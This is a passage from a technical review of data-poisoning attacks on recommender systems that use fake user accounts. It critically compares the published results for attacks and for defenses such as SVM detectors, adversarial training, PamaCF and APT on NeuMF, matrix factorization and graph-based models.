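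These effects from very few accounts are small, and on MovieLens-1M they are hard to distinguish from chance. Mao and colleagues report two sets of results without an attack, which should differ only because of random variation in training. On Mult-VAE, the hit ratio was 6.41 percent in one set and 7.04 percent in the other. Adding three fake users raised the first to 6.72 percent, and adding one raised the second to 7.25 percent. Both gains are smaller than the difference between the two results without an attack.

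IndirectAD's advantage over Tang and colleagues' attack is also uncertain. In the main comparison on WRMF, with ten fake users and a randomly chosen audience from the book data, the older attack scores zero and IndirectAD scores 0.40 percent. In a later experiment, apparently with the same settings, they score 0.31 and 0.74 percent. With five fake users, that experiment gives 0.15 and 0.19 percent, with reported spreads of 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap.

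It is also unclear how much promoting the trigger contributes. When Mao and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the trigger, to 0.9, which puts most of it on the target, the hit ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 percent. If raising the trigger were essential, the attack should have weakened at 0.9. The trigger may simply work as a well-chosen filler item that all the fake users share. The choice of trigger does matter, because the hit ratio was 0.53 percent instead of 1.14 percent when the intended audience already ranked the trigger higher than other people did.

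### Recent tests on matrix factorization and NeuMF

Mao and colleagues did not test NeuMF. Nguyen and colleagues did, when they reran several older attacks to compare them with their own. These are their HR@10 results for unpopular targets:

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Random fillers | Bandwagon | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Matrix factorization (BPR) | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 0.0062 | 0.0115 |
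| MovieLens-100K | NeuMF | 0.0022 | 0.0047 | 0.0068 | 0.0122 |
| Netflix | Matrix factorization (BPR) | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0027 | 0.0055 |
| Netflix | NeuMF | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |

All the attacks on a given dataset and victim model used the same number of fake users, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report that number for these results. Readers can therefore use the table to rank the attacks, but not to tell how much promotion a given number of fake users achieves.

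This ranking partly disagrees with the earlier one. Here PGA's hit ratio is 2.6 to 3.1 times that of random fillers, but it was at most 1.3 times as high in Huang and colleagues' experiments with unpopular targets on NeuMF at an attack size of 5 percent. The smaller advantage fits PGA's published formulas better, because they leave the fillers random. The newer implementation may choose fillers differently.

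Nguyen and colleagues' own attack reached a hit ratio of 0.0400 on matrix factorization and 0.0350 on NeuMF for MovieLens-100K, about three times PGA's. Even so, the target appeared on only about one list in 25 at best. The attack uses language-model agents to run the fake accounts over 18 rounds and change tactics as the target's rank moves. PGA gets no such feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents choose better ratings from the same information.

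Gradient-based attacks on matrix factorization trained on implicit data also produce modest gains. In 2026, Xie and colleagues found that Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens-1M raised HR@10 by 32 percent on WRMF, the model used to compute the fake users, and by 16 percent on matrix factorization trained with BPR.

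## Attacks built on an incorrect copy of the model or data

In the last of those results, the attack gained only half as much when the target recommender differed from the attacker's surrogate. A real attacker may also lack some of the ratings, guess the wrong number of factors or layers, or train a different kind of recommender.

An attack's advantage over random fillers is a better measure of how much such errors weaken it than the hit ratio alone. Any fillers produce some promotion, so the hit ratio can remain high even if the optimization has become useless.

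### Missing ratings and the wrong number of factors

Fang and colleagues tested the S-attack on incomplete data at an attack size of 3 percent. They revealed the graph of users and the items they rated outward from the target item, starting with the users who had rated it, then the other items those users had rated, and so on up to a set amount of data. The attack improved as the attacker saw more ratings, and it outperformed Li and colleagues' SGLD attack throughout. The attacker did not know that the victim model had 64 factors, but different guesses gave similar hit ratios.

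The setup is realistic because a crawler that starts at the target's page and follows its reviewers would collect ratings in much the same order. It also favors the attacker, who sees the target's own ratings before any others. By contrast, in a random 30 percent sample of the music data, an average item would keep only about two of its six ratings.

An attack size of 3 percent also makes errors in the surrogate hard to detect, because PGA's random fillers already achieve about nine tenths of the S-attack's gain. The S-attack uses its surrogate only to choose fillers, so a wrong number of factors can at worst produce a bad list of fillers. If that list were no better than random, the hit ratio would probably fall by only about a tenth. The same errors could reduce the hit ratio much more at an attack size of 0.3 percent, where PGA achieves at most a third of the S-attack's gain, but Fang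 and colleagues did not report that test.

Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 30 percent of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, spread over all users. In a second test, the attacker had every rating by 30 percent of the users. These are the HR@10 results for random targets with fake users equal to 5 percent of real ones:

| Attack | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison model | 0.0099 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
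| Random fillers | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Bandwagon | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0057 |
| PGA | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0035 |

With 30 percent of the ratings, the poison model reached about 56 of the 6,040 users instead of 60. Its advantage over random fillers fell from about 18 users to 14.

The bandwagon results suggest that a difference of four users may mean little. The bandwagon attack needs only a list of the most popular 10% of films, which can be compiled from 300,000 ratings, and it chooses 90% of its fillers at random. Yet its hit ratio fell by 0.0020, nearly three times as much as the poison model's, and was then lower than that of random fillers. PGA's hit ratio also fell by 0.0020, although its published version chooses fillers at random. Either these attacks used the data in some way that Huang and colleagues do not describe, or a new set of fake users can change the hit ratio by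 about 0.002 by chance. If the changes were due to chance, the experiment can't show whether missing data weakened the poison model.

MovieLens-1M is also unusually dense. A 30% sample of its ratings still has about 50 per user and is nearly eight times as dense as the complete Yelp data. A 30% sample of the Amazon music data would have about three ratings per user. Neither study tested an attacker who can see reviews but not the purchases and clicks that a site trains on.

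### A different number of layers in NeuMF

To test a wrong architecture, Huang and colleagues kept the fake users they had already computed and changed the number of perceptron layers in the victim model. On MovieLens-100K, with random targets and an attack size of 5 percent, HR@10 was 0.0150 instead of 0.0151. Other cases changed more. The next table gives the poison model's advantage over random fillers, again at 5 percent:

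| Dataset | Targets | Same layers as surrogate | Different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Random | 0.0073 | 0.0067 |
| MovieLens-100K | Unpopular | 0.0181 | 0.0111 |
| Last.fm | Random | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| Last.fm | Unpopular | 0.0043 | 0.0083 |

For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, the advantage fell by nearly 40 percent, from about 17 users to 10. Random fillers did slightly better against the changed victim, so that victim was not simply harder to attack. The drop is the study's best evidence that an attacker can overfit fillers to one architecture. For unpopular artists on Last.fm, however, the advantage nearly doubled, from about 3 users to 6.

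With few fake users, the surrogate sometimes gave no advantage. For random targets on Last.fm at an attack size of 1 percent, the poison model had the lowest hit ratio of the four attacks, at 0.0022. Random fillers reached 0.0024 and PGA 0.0028. Each of these ratios corresponds to two people or fewer, so the ranking means little.

The wrong number of layers is a mild error, since the victim keeps its factorization branch, its log loss and its sampled zeros.

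### Surrogates from a different model family

Tang and colleagues tested larger mismatches on Gowalla. Each attack generated 131 fake users to promote five popular places, and they trained each victim model from scratch on the real and fake data combined. The surrogates were WRMF trained by gradient descent, with the last 10 percent of the steps unrolled; WRMF solved by alternating least squares, with the older approximation that holds user vectors fixed; and the item autoencoder, with and without unrolling.

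The victims included both surrogate models and NeuMF. Three others work differently:

- Mult-VAE, a variational autoencoder, compresses a user's history into a probability distribution and reconstructs it to predict what else the user would choose.
- Collaborative metric learning places users and items in a space and recommends the items nearest to each user.
- Item-based collaborative filtering, a neighborhood method, recommends items whose past users overlap with those of the items a person has already chosen.

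Fake users optimized against WRMF trained by gradient descent transferred best and worked well on all the other victims. Those optimized against WRMF trained by alternating least squares did much worse in most cases. Both attacks use the same kind of recommender, so the likely cause is the cruder gradient in the second attack.

Fake users optimized on an autoencoder had a larger effect on the autoencoder victim than those optimized on other surrogates. They also worked well against Mult-VAE, which has a similar structure, when the attacker used only the partial derivative. Unrolling the autoencoder's training usually didn't improve transfer. Every attack except the one from gradient-descent WRMF lost much of its effect against the neighborhood method. Random fillers worked against some victims, but inconsistently.

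Metric learning uses distances instead of inner products, but this made little difference. Tang and colleagues infer that the fake users move the target closer to real users in the latent space, which also raises its inner product with their vectors.

Their experiment with targets of different popularity gives figures for the best surrogate. Below, the gain in HR@50 on each victim is a percentage of the gain on WRMF, the victim that matched the surrogate:

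| Target popularity | Item autoencoder | NeuMF | Mult-VAE | Metric learning | Neighborhood method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 58% | 20% | 185% | 112% | 270% |
| Upper torso | 35% | 118% | 60% | 94% | 240% |
| Lower torso | 68% | 73% | 14% | 70% | 28% |
| Tail | 75% | 88% | 50% | 87% | 70% |

Five of the 20 figures exceed 100 percent, so a mismatch does not always weaken the attack. For the most popular places, the neighborhood method was far more vulnerable than the model the attacker had optimized for. For the least popular half, the attack gained less on every mismatched victim than on WRMF, though NeuMF came close. Each row covers only five places, so the individual figures are rough.

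This experiment did not include random fillers, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the surrogate. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested both attacks on a larger version of the Gowalla data, random fillers reached nearly twice as many NeuMF users as Tang and colleagues' attack. An attack that transfers to NeuMF, meaning that it raises the hit ratio, can therefore still do worse than one that needs no model.

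The Amazon book test by Mao and colleagues used an attack built with incomplete data and the wrong model. Ten fake users reached a third fewer people on each of the two autoencoders than on WRMF, but the effect was very small even on WRMF.

### Fake users optimized for a neighborhood method

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, tested transfer in the other direction. Their attack, UNAttack, targets a recommender that predicts a person's preferences from the 30 most similar users. For fake user $v$ and real user $u$, the loss is

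$$(1-\omega)\sum_{k\in K_u}\sigma(s_{uk}-s_{uv}) + \omega\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}\sigma(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two users' ratings, $K_u$ is the set of $u$'s nearest neighbors, and $\omega$ sets the balance. The first sum falls as the fake user becomes more similar to $u$ than the current neighbors are. The second falls as the target overtakes the items on $u$'s list. As in the S-attack, the attacker keeps the items with the highest optimized ratings as fillers and draws new ratings for them from each item's distribution.

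Chen and colleagues then added the same kind of fake users to the training data of matrix factorization with BPR and of neural collaborative filtering (NCF). These are the HR@20 results for random targets at an attack size of 2 percent:

| Dataset | Fake users | Neighborhood method | Matrix factorization (BPR) | NCF | NCF, random fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 30 | 0.1274 | 0.2565 | 0.2223 | 0.0312 |
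| MovieLens-100K | 19 | 0.0911 | 0.0247 | 0.0247 | 0.0154 |
| Amazon video | 48 | 0.1794 | 0.4082 | 0.3260 | 0.0652 |

On the two sparser datasets, the fake users were more effective against both models they had not been optimized for than against the one they had. Chen and colleagues suggest that different collaborative filtering methods learn similar correlations between users' histories. In a factor model, people with similar ratings get similar vectors, and a high rating pulls the target item's vector toward the vector of the person who gave it. A fake user who resembles many real users is therefore useful against both kinds of recommender.

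These hit ratios are much higher than those Huang and colleagues measured on NeuMF, but sparse data and longer lists account for part of the difference. By the previous section's rule of thumb, random fillers give a target about as much exposure as a genuine item with the same number of interactions. For a target of average popularity, the rule predicts hit ratios of about 0.031, 0.017 and 0.059 for the three datasets, close to the results in the last column. With UNAttack's fillers, the hit ratios are about 7 times as high as those results on FilmTrust and 5 times as high on Amazon, but only 1.6 times as high on the denser MovieLens data.

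The Amazon result for matrix factorization deserves less weight. With random fillers, the hit ratio was 0.0174 at an attack size of 0.5 percent, 0.0874 at 1 percent and 0.0132 at 2 percent. Doubling the number of fake users should not remove most of the effect, so either training was unstable or the published numbers contain an error.

### Sharpness-aware poisoning

These experiments use fake users that the attacker optimized for a single surrogate. With the shifted gradient described earlier, which Xie and colleagues proposed in April 2026, the attacker optimizes for a range of similar models instead. Their method, SharpAP, can be added to any attack that follows a gradient. It turns the bilevel problem into one with three levels:

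$$\min_{\tilde R}\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\Delta) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,R\cup\tilde R)$$

The innermost level trains the surrogate. The middle level searches within distance $\epsilon$ of the trained parameters for the model on which the attack works worst. The outer level chooses the fake data that work best against that model.

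Xie and colleagues approximate the search with a single step. To first order, the attacker's loss rises fastest along its own gradient, so the worst shift of length $\epsilon$ is

$$\hat\Delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|}$$

They then compute the gradient for the fake data at $\theta^*+\hat\Delta$, update the data, and retrain the surrogate. Adding this step to Tang and colleagues' attack raised the running time on MovieLens-1M from 465 to 483 seconds.

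Suppose one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate with a gradient of length 10, and another gives a loss of 1.2 with a gradient of length 2. An ordinary attack selects the first set because its loss is lower. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the estimated worst-case losses are $1.0+0.05\times10=1.5$ and $1.2+0.05\times2=1.3$, so SharpAP selects the second. The second set is less successful on the surrogate, but its loss is less sensitive to the exact parameters.

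Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the attacker's loss against the victim, but they assume that the victim's parameters lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's. This is rarely true of factor models, because rotating all the latent vectors together can move the parameters a long way without changing any prediction. Even WRMF retrained from a new random start would usually end up more than $\epsilon$ away. NeuMF has layer weights and extra embeddings that WRMF lacks, so the distance between their parameters isn't defined. The bound therefore doesn't explain why SharpAP would transfer to other models, and the case for SharpAP depends on experiments.

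The main experiments use WRMF as the surrogate and fake users equal to 1 percent of real ones. A hit means that at least one of five targets enters a user's top 20. LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL are recommenders that refine factor vectors by combining them across a graph of users and items. For MovieLens-1M, the last column gives the range of improvements when Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five existing attacks, including Tang and colleagues':

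| Victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | With SharpAP | Improvement across five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 | 4–6% |
| Matrix factorization (BPR) | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 | 28–37% |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 | 12–34% |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 | 8–18% |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 | 7–17% |

The improvement is smallest on WRMF, as expected for a method designed to help with other models. On matrix factorization with BPR, Tang and colleagues' attack reached about 23 more users than no attack, and SharpAP raised this to 84, an increase well beyond the reported spread between runs. Xie and colleagues say SharpAP raises the hit ratio by 48 percent on BPR and 27 percent on WRMF, but those figures compare it with no attack. Compared with the original attack, the increases are 30 and 5 percent.

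Most of the extra exposure goes to items that are already popular. On BPR, SharpAP reached about 127 more users when the targets came from the most popular fifth of the films, but only about 4 more when they came from the rest. The effect was also small on the larger Amazon books catalog, where 526 fake users raised the number of BPR users reached from about 61 to 66, and SharpAP raised it to 74.

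SharpAP improved every attack that aimed at all users. One result got worse in the group attacks, which try to promote items to women more than to men. For one of the five attacks, the difference between the groups' top-10 hit ratios for unpopular items on LightGCN fell from 0.0040 to 0.0030. The top-20 difference rose in the same test, so the drop may be noise.

Choosing the radius $\epsilon$ is a more practical problem. If $\epsilon$ is too small, SharpAP behaves like the original attack, and if it is too large, the shifted model stops resembling a working recommender and the attack weakens. Xie and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, after comparing several values with LightGCN as the victim, but an attacker without access to the victim can't run that comparison.

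They also repeated the MovieLens-1M test with LightGCN as the surrogate. Without SharpAP, this made Tang and colleagues' attack more effective on LightGCN but less effective on WRMF and BPR, so the more complex surrogate did not transfer better. With SharpAP, the reported hit ratios are 0.0783 on WRMF and 0.0434 on BPR, identical to those from the WRMF surrogate. Two different sets of fake users are unlikely to give the same averages to four decimal places on both victim models, so one pair may be a copying error. None of the experiments include NeuMF, so SharpAP's effect on neural collaborative filtering is unknown.

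### How far the full-knowledge results carry over

Full knowledge of the model and data seems to matter less for attacking NeuMF than the strength of that assumption suggests. Hit ratios were already low with a perfect copy, and modest errors in the data or the number of layers usually lowered them only a little. The attacker risks losing the extra promotion from well-chosen fillers, but this often amounted to only a few users even with a perfect copy.

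The largest full-knowledge results have been tested the most narrowly. Fang and colleagues' hit ratios of 60 percent or more come from matrix factorization trained only on observed star ratings, and their partial-knowledge test used the same kind of victim. They did not try the same fake users on a model that also fits blank cells. Fitting blank cells is the difference that best explains why hit ratios on NeuMF are so much lower. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the victim trains only on observed ratings could lose most of the predicted effect, even with every rating and the right number of factors.

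## Detecting optimized fake users and training models to resist them

A site can respond to fake users by finding them and deleting their ratings before training, or by training the recommender so that a small group of accounts has less influence on it.

### Rating statistics that can expose a fake user

Most detectors start from a few numbers computed from each user's ratings. One of the best known is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA). It measures how far a user's ratings lie from everyone else's and gives more weight to items that few people have rated. If $m_i$ is item $i$'s mean rating, $c_i$ its number of ratings, and $n_u$ the number of items that user $u$ rated, then

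$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i\in\Omega_u}\frac{\left|r_{ui}-m_i\right|}{c_i}$$

A rating one star away from the mean adds 0.0025 to the RDMA sum if the film has 400 ratings and 0.25 if it has 4. Real people mostly rate popular items, so a fake user with randomly chosen filler items tends to have a high RDMA even if its ratings are ordinary.

Huang and colleagues use four more features of this kind. Two are variants of RDMA, one without the division by $n_u$ and one that divides by $c_i^2$ instead of $c_i$. Another averages the squared deviations and ignores popularity. The last is the gap in average rating between the items a user gave the top rating and the rest. An account that gives only the target 5 stars and averages 3.5 on its fillers has a gap of 1.5.

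A large attack can hide its ratings of the target item from RDMA, because they shift the item's mean and increase its rating count. Suppose an item has 6 honest ratings that average 3.5 stars. A single fake 5-star rating adds 0.18 to the fake user's RDMA sum. If 27 fake users rate the item, the mean rises to 4.73 and each rating adds only 0.008. With 442 fake users, each adds about 0.00004. Detection then depends on the filler ratings, and the S-attack makes those harder to detect by drawing them from each item's real rating distribution.

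A support vector machine (SVM) turns the features into a decision. It treats each user as a point $f_u$ whose coordinates are the features, with a label $z_u$ of 1 for fake and $-1$ for real, and finds the weights $a$ and offset $b$ that minimize

$$\tfrac12\|a\|^2 + C\sum_u \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - z_u(a^\top f_u + b)\big)$$

The sum penalizes points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the first term keeps the gap between the two groups wide. The site flags any user for whom $a^\top f_u+b$ is positive. Huang and colleagues found that rescaling the features first helped considerably, which makes sense when some features divide by $c_i$ and others by $c_i^2$.

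### Filtering out the S-attack

Fang and colleagues trained a separate SVM for each attack, using six features, 800 of that attack's fake users and 800 randomly chosen real users. They then deleted everyone the SVM flagged and measured the hit ratio again. These are the S-attack's HR@10 results:

| Attack size | Yelp, unfiltered | Yelp, filtered | Amazon music, unfiltered | Amazon music, filtered |
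|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.0643 | 0.0242 | 0.0543 | 0.0199 |
| 0.5% | 0.2262 | 0.0474 | 0.1521 | 0.0342 |
| 1% | 0.4415 | 0.1831 | 0.2567 | 0.1215 |
| 3% | 0.5429 | 0.3968 | 0.4172 | 0.2994 |
| 5% | 0.6813 | 0.4501 | 0.6021 | 0.3704 |

With 58 fake users on Yelp, filtering cut the number of people reached by 79 percent, from about 2,609 to 547. With 577 fake users, it cut the number by only 34 percent, from 7,858 to 5,191.

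The detector seems to have removed a larger share of the fake users in the larger attack. A hit ratio of 0.4501 is what about 135 unfiltered accounts would achieve, based on interpolation between the unfiltered results. If the fake users who escaped were as effective as the rest, the filter removed about three quarters of the 577, compared with a little over half in the 1 percent attack. The hit ratio still fell less in the larger attack because the first hundred or so accounts produce most of the promotion.

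Fang and colleagues conclude that their attacks "remain effective" under detection. That is fair for the large attacks, and even 547 people is far more than the dozen or so who would see the target without an attack. But their most striking result was the effect of an attack with just 0.5 percent fake users, and the filter removed nearly four fifths of that effect.

The detector also had an unusual advantage because it was trained on the output of the same attack it was tested against. Its 800 training examples were about 14 times the number of fake users in the 0.5 percent attack on Yelp. To get such examples, a site would need to have caught an earlier campaign that used the same method or to have run the attacker's code itself. A detector using the same features would probably catch fewer accounts in an unfamiliar attack.

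Filtering also makes realistic profiles more important to an attack's success. At 0.5 percent on Yelp, PGA and the Langevin-sampling attack (SGLD), which keeps its ratings close to real ones, had similar hit ratios of 0.1623 and 0.1757 before filtering. After filtering, PGA fell to 0.0062 and SGLD to 0.0278, so SGLD reached more than four times as many people.

Fang and colleagues mention that the filter also removes a small number of real users, but they give no rate and did not measure how filtering affected the quality of recommendations. With no attack, filtering lowered the targets' hit ratio from 0.0015 to 0.0010 on Yelp and from 0.0017 to 0.0011 on the music data, presumably because it deleted people who had honestly rated those items.

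### A two-stage detector for the poison-model attack

Huang and colleagues report how many real users their detector flags. They trained an SVM on 300 fake and 300 real users from MovieLens-100K, then added a second stage, called target item analysis, to protect real users from deletion. This stage counts the top ratings each item received from flagged users. An item with more than four becomes a suspected target, and the site deletes only the flagged users who gave a suspected target the top rating.

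Against fake users with random fillers, this method missed at most 2 percent of them and deleted almost no real users. Against the poison-model attack, it missed between 23 and 38 percent of the fake users, depending on attack size, and deleted about 13 percent of the real ones. At an attack size of 5 percent, it deleted 36 of 47 fake users and about 122 of the 943 real ones. At 0.5 percent, it deleted about 3 of 5 fake users and 119 real ones, or nearly 40 real users for every fake user deleted.

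Target item analysis helped little here because the SVM had already flagged 133 real users. In a group that large, many popular films have more than four top ratings, so they look like targets. For the random attack, the SVM flagged only 10 real users.

The error rates could be higher on a live site. Each reported rate is a whole number of users divided by 943, so the rates appear to include the 300 real users on whom the SVM trained. The SVM also flags the same share of real users at every attack size. This suggests that Huang and colleagues computed those users' features from clean data, whereas on a live site the fake ratings would have shifted the items' means and counts.

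At a 5 percent attack size, filtering cut the poison-model attack's HR@10 from 0.0151 to 0.0067, compared with 0.0025 with no attack. The target reached about 6 people instead of 14, so deleting three quarters of the fake users removed two thirds of the attack's gain. On Yelp, deleting a similar share removed only a third of the hit ratio. How often NeuMF recommends the target grows almost in proportion to the number of fake users, so an imperfect detector helps more against attacks on NeuMF.

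These features need star ratings, but NeuMF usually trains on implicit data. If every entry is a 1, every deviation from the mean is zero, which is why Huang and colleagues left Last.fm out of this test. MovieLens has star ratings, which a detector can use even though NeuMF doesn't train on them. An attacker can easily evade target item analysis by giving the target 4 stars instead of 5, because the analysis counts only top ratings and both ratings promote the target equally after conversion to implicit data. Huang and colleagues suggest other ways to evade the analysis, such as leaving the target out of some profiles or repeating fillers less often, but did not test them against the detector.

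### A detector trained on a different attack

The 2024 comparison by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how well a detector handles attacks it was not trained on. They trained GraphRfi, which combines a graph neural network with a random forest, only on fake users from the random attack, then tested it on four attacks against NeuMF on Gowalla. It cut the number of people reached by the random attack from about 121 to 72 and by the bandwagon attack from 265 to 145. For the two optimized attacks, the number fell from 14 to 12 with the poison model and rose from 63 to 74 with the unrolled attack. Both changes are small relative to the variation between runs, so the detector had no clear effect on either attack.

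GraphRfi also made matrix factorization less accurate on clean data, lowering Recall@20, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in their top 20 recommendations, from 11.35 to 10.43 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to detectors mistaking real users for fake ones.

### Clusters in another model's latent space

Fake users with ordinary ratings may still have unusual latent vectors in a trained recommender. Tang and colleagues first compared the popularity of the places that fake and real users had visited in the Gowalla data. Random fillers stood out, but the unrolled attack's fake users differed only marginally from real ones. They then projected the users' latent vectors onto two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most.

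In the latent space of WRMF, the attacker's surrogate, the unrolled attack's fake users did not cluster, while fake users with random fillers did. In the latent space of Mult-VAE, a different type of recommender, the unrolled attack's fake users also looked suspicious. This may be because the attacker's optimization uses only the surrogate's vectors, so it does nothing to keep the fake users from clustering in another model.

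In 2026, Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in LightGCN, a graph-based recommender. They plotted 1,000 real users and all 60 fake ones from an attack on MovieLens-1M. The fake users from Tang and colleagues' attack formed tight clusters, but those computed with SharpAP, which optimizes against a shifted version of the surrogate, were spread among the real users.

A site could therefore train a second recommender of a different type just to inspect its users. Tang and colleagues suggest that a site that has identified a few fake accounts should also suspect their neighbors in latent space. This evidence all comes from plots, though. Neither study measured how many fake users such a search would find, or how many groups of real people with similar tastes it would flag by mistake.

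### Adversarial training of latent vectors

Detection requires a decision about each account. Adversarial training leaves all the accounts in the data and changes the loss instead. The standard version, adversarial personalized ranking (APR), dates from 2018 and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta)$$

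Here $\theta$ contains the user and item vectors, and $w$ sets the weight of the second term. At each step, the site finds the small shift $\Delta$ in the vectors that damages its recommendations most, then trains the model to do well despite that shift. In practice, it approximates $\Delta$ with a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient. The SharpAP attack uses almost the same calculation, with the attacker's loss in place of the site's. Fake users cause damage by shifting these vectors, so a model that tolerates shifts should be harder to manipulate.

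Zhang and colleagues analyze why this helps in a simplified recommender with one item. Each user either likes it ($r_u=1$) or dislikes it ($r_u=-1$), the model predicts the sign of $x_u^\top y$, and the loss is $-\sum_u r_u\,x_u^\top y$. An ordinary training step with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,r_u\,y$ to the user's vector. For a single user, the shift of the item vector that does the most damage is $-\epsilon\,r_u x_u/\|x_u\|$. Adding the gradient of the second term at that shift gives

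$$x_u \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac{\eta w\epsilon}{\|x_u\|}\Big)x_u + \eta(1+w)\,r_u\,y$$

The user's old vector shrinks and the new rating counts for more, so the model corrects its mistakes faster. Suppose a user likes the item but has $x_u=-0.25$, with $y=1$ and $\eta=0.1$. An ordinary step moves $x_u$ to $-0.15$, so the prediction is still wrong. With $w=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the vector first shrinks to $-0.15$ and then gains 0.2, which gives 0.05 and a correct prediction.

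Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, adversarial training leads to fewer wrong predictions than ordinary training after the same number of passes over the data, with or without fake users. The proof assumes that users' tastes are strong relative to the noise in their starting vectors, and that $\epsilon$ stays below $\|x_u\|/(\eta w)$, above which the old vector would reverse direction.

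Part of this advantage comes from taking larger steps. With $\epsilon=0$ and $w=1$, the loss is doubled, and the vector in the example moves to $-0.05$. A site could get this half of the improvement over an ordinary step by doubling the learning rate. The theorem also concerns errors in predicting real users' preferences, not the target's hit ratio. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, the target reached more than half of the users while accuracy hardly changed, so the case for adversarial training as a defense against promotion depends on experiments.

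### How large a shift each user can tolerate

Within that limit on $\epsilon$, Zhang and colleagues prove that a larger $\epsilon$ improves their bounds on how much the error falls in each pass. The limit is higher for users with longer vectors. A shift of 0.5 can reverse a vector of length 0.4 but hardly affects one of length 5. Their method, PamaCF, therefore replaces the single $\epsilon$ with one for each user:

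$$\epsilon_u = \rho\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|x_u\|-\overline{\|x\|}}{\overline{\|x\|}}\right)$$

where $\overline{\|x\|}$ is the average length of the users' vectors. A user with a vector of average length gets $0.5\rho$, one with a vector twice as long gets $0.73\rho$, and one with a vector near zero gets $0.27\rho$.

The formula keeps only the direction of the theoretical result. With a learning rate of 0.01, $w=1$ and a vector of length 1, the limit would be 100, but Zhang and colleagues searched values of $\rho$ from 0.1 to 1. They did find a limit in practice when they varied the shift for five users of a matrix factorization model. Recommendations improved up to a different point for each user and then quickly got worse.

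They tested PamaCF against the same 1 percent attacks on Gowalla as GraphRfi. The table converts the average HR@50 into the approximate number of people reached, out of 29,858:

| Victim | Attack | No defense | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Random fillers | 44 | 60 | 21 |
| Matrix factorization | Bandwagon | 36 | 55 | 19 |
| Matrix factorization | Poison model | 60 | 10 | 6 |
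| Matrix factorization | Unrolled | 73 | 78 | 24 |
| NeuMF | Random fillers | 121 | 28 | 22 |
| NeuMF | Bandwagon | 265 | 142 | 50 |
| NeuMF | Poison model | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| NeuMF | Unrolled | 63 | 127 | 56 |

PamaCF reduced the effect of every attack. On matrix factorization, it cut the number of people reached by 90 percent for the poison model and 68 percent for the unrolled attack. It helped much less against the same two attacks on NeuMF, where the drop from 63 to 56 people is well within the variation between runs.

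APR was unreliable. In half of the tests, the target reached more people with APR than without it. Most of these increases could be due to chance, but the increase from 63 to 127 people for the unrolled attack on NeuMF is larger than the reported spreads. Using a single shift size for all users can apparently make a recommender easier to attack.

### The effect on accuracy

PamaCF raised Recall@20 on clean Gowalla data from 11.35 to 13.48 percent for matrix factorization and from 9.93 to 10.26 percent for NeuMF, whereas adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on clean data. Its main drawbacks are at least one extra gradient calculation per training step and two more settings to tune. Setting $w$ too high gradually reduces the accuracy gain.

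Some of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. NDCG@20 is an accuracy score that gives more credit for placing relevant items near the top of the list. For undefended LightGCN, it was 8.27 percent on clean data and 10.10 percent after the poison-model attack. Fake users are unlikely to improve recommendations by a fifth, so the clean model was probably not trained as well. PamaCF improved on LightGCN's NDCG by 24 percent on the clean data but only 1 percent on the poisoned data. Undefended matrix factorization also scored higher after the attack, but PamaCF still improved on its NDCG by 34 percent.

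### Adversarial poisoning training and the 2026 tests

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) proposes adversarial poisoning training (APT), in which the site adds its own artificial users, with ratings chosen to lower the recommender's training loss. APT uses influence functions to estimate which ratings would lower the loss most. These users should strengthen the patterns in the real data and reduce the influence of the attacker's fake users. But the site can't separate real ratings from fake ones, so the training loss also includes the attacker's ratings.

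Xie and colleagues tested APT, PamaCF and a filter that uses PCA to find and remove suspected fake users. They attacked MovieLens-1M with fake users equal to 1 percent of real ones. These are some of their HR@10 results:

| Victim | Attack | No defense | PCA filter | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (BPR) | Unrolled | 0.0125 | 0.0121 | 0.0113 | 0.0119 |
| Matrix factorization (BPR) | Unrolled with SharpAP | 0.0181 | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 |
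| LightGCN | Unrolled | 0.0186 | 0.0184 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| LightGCN | Unrolled with SharpAP | 0.0259 | 0.0241 | 0.0253 | 0.0216 |

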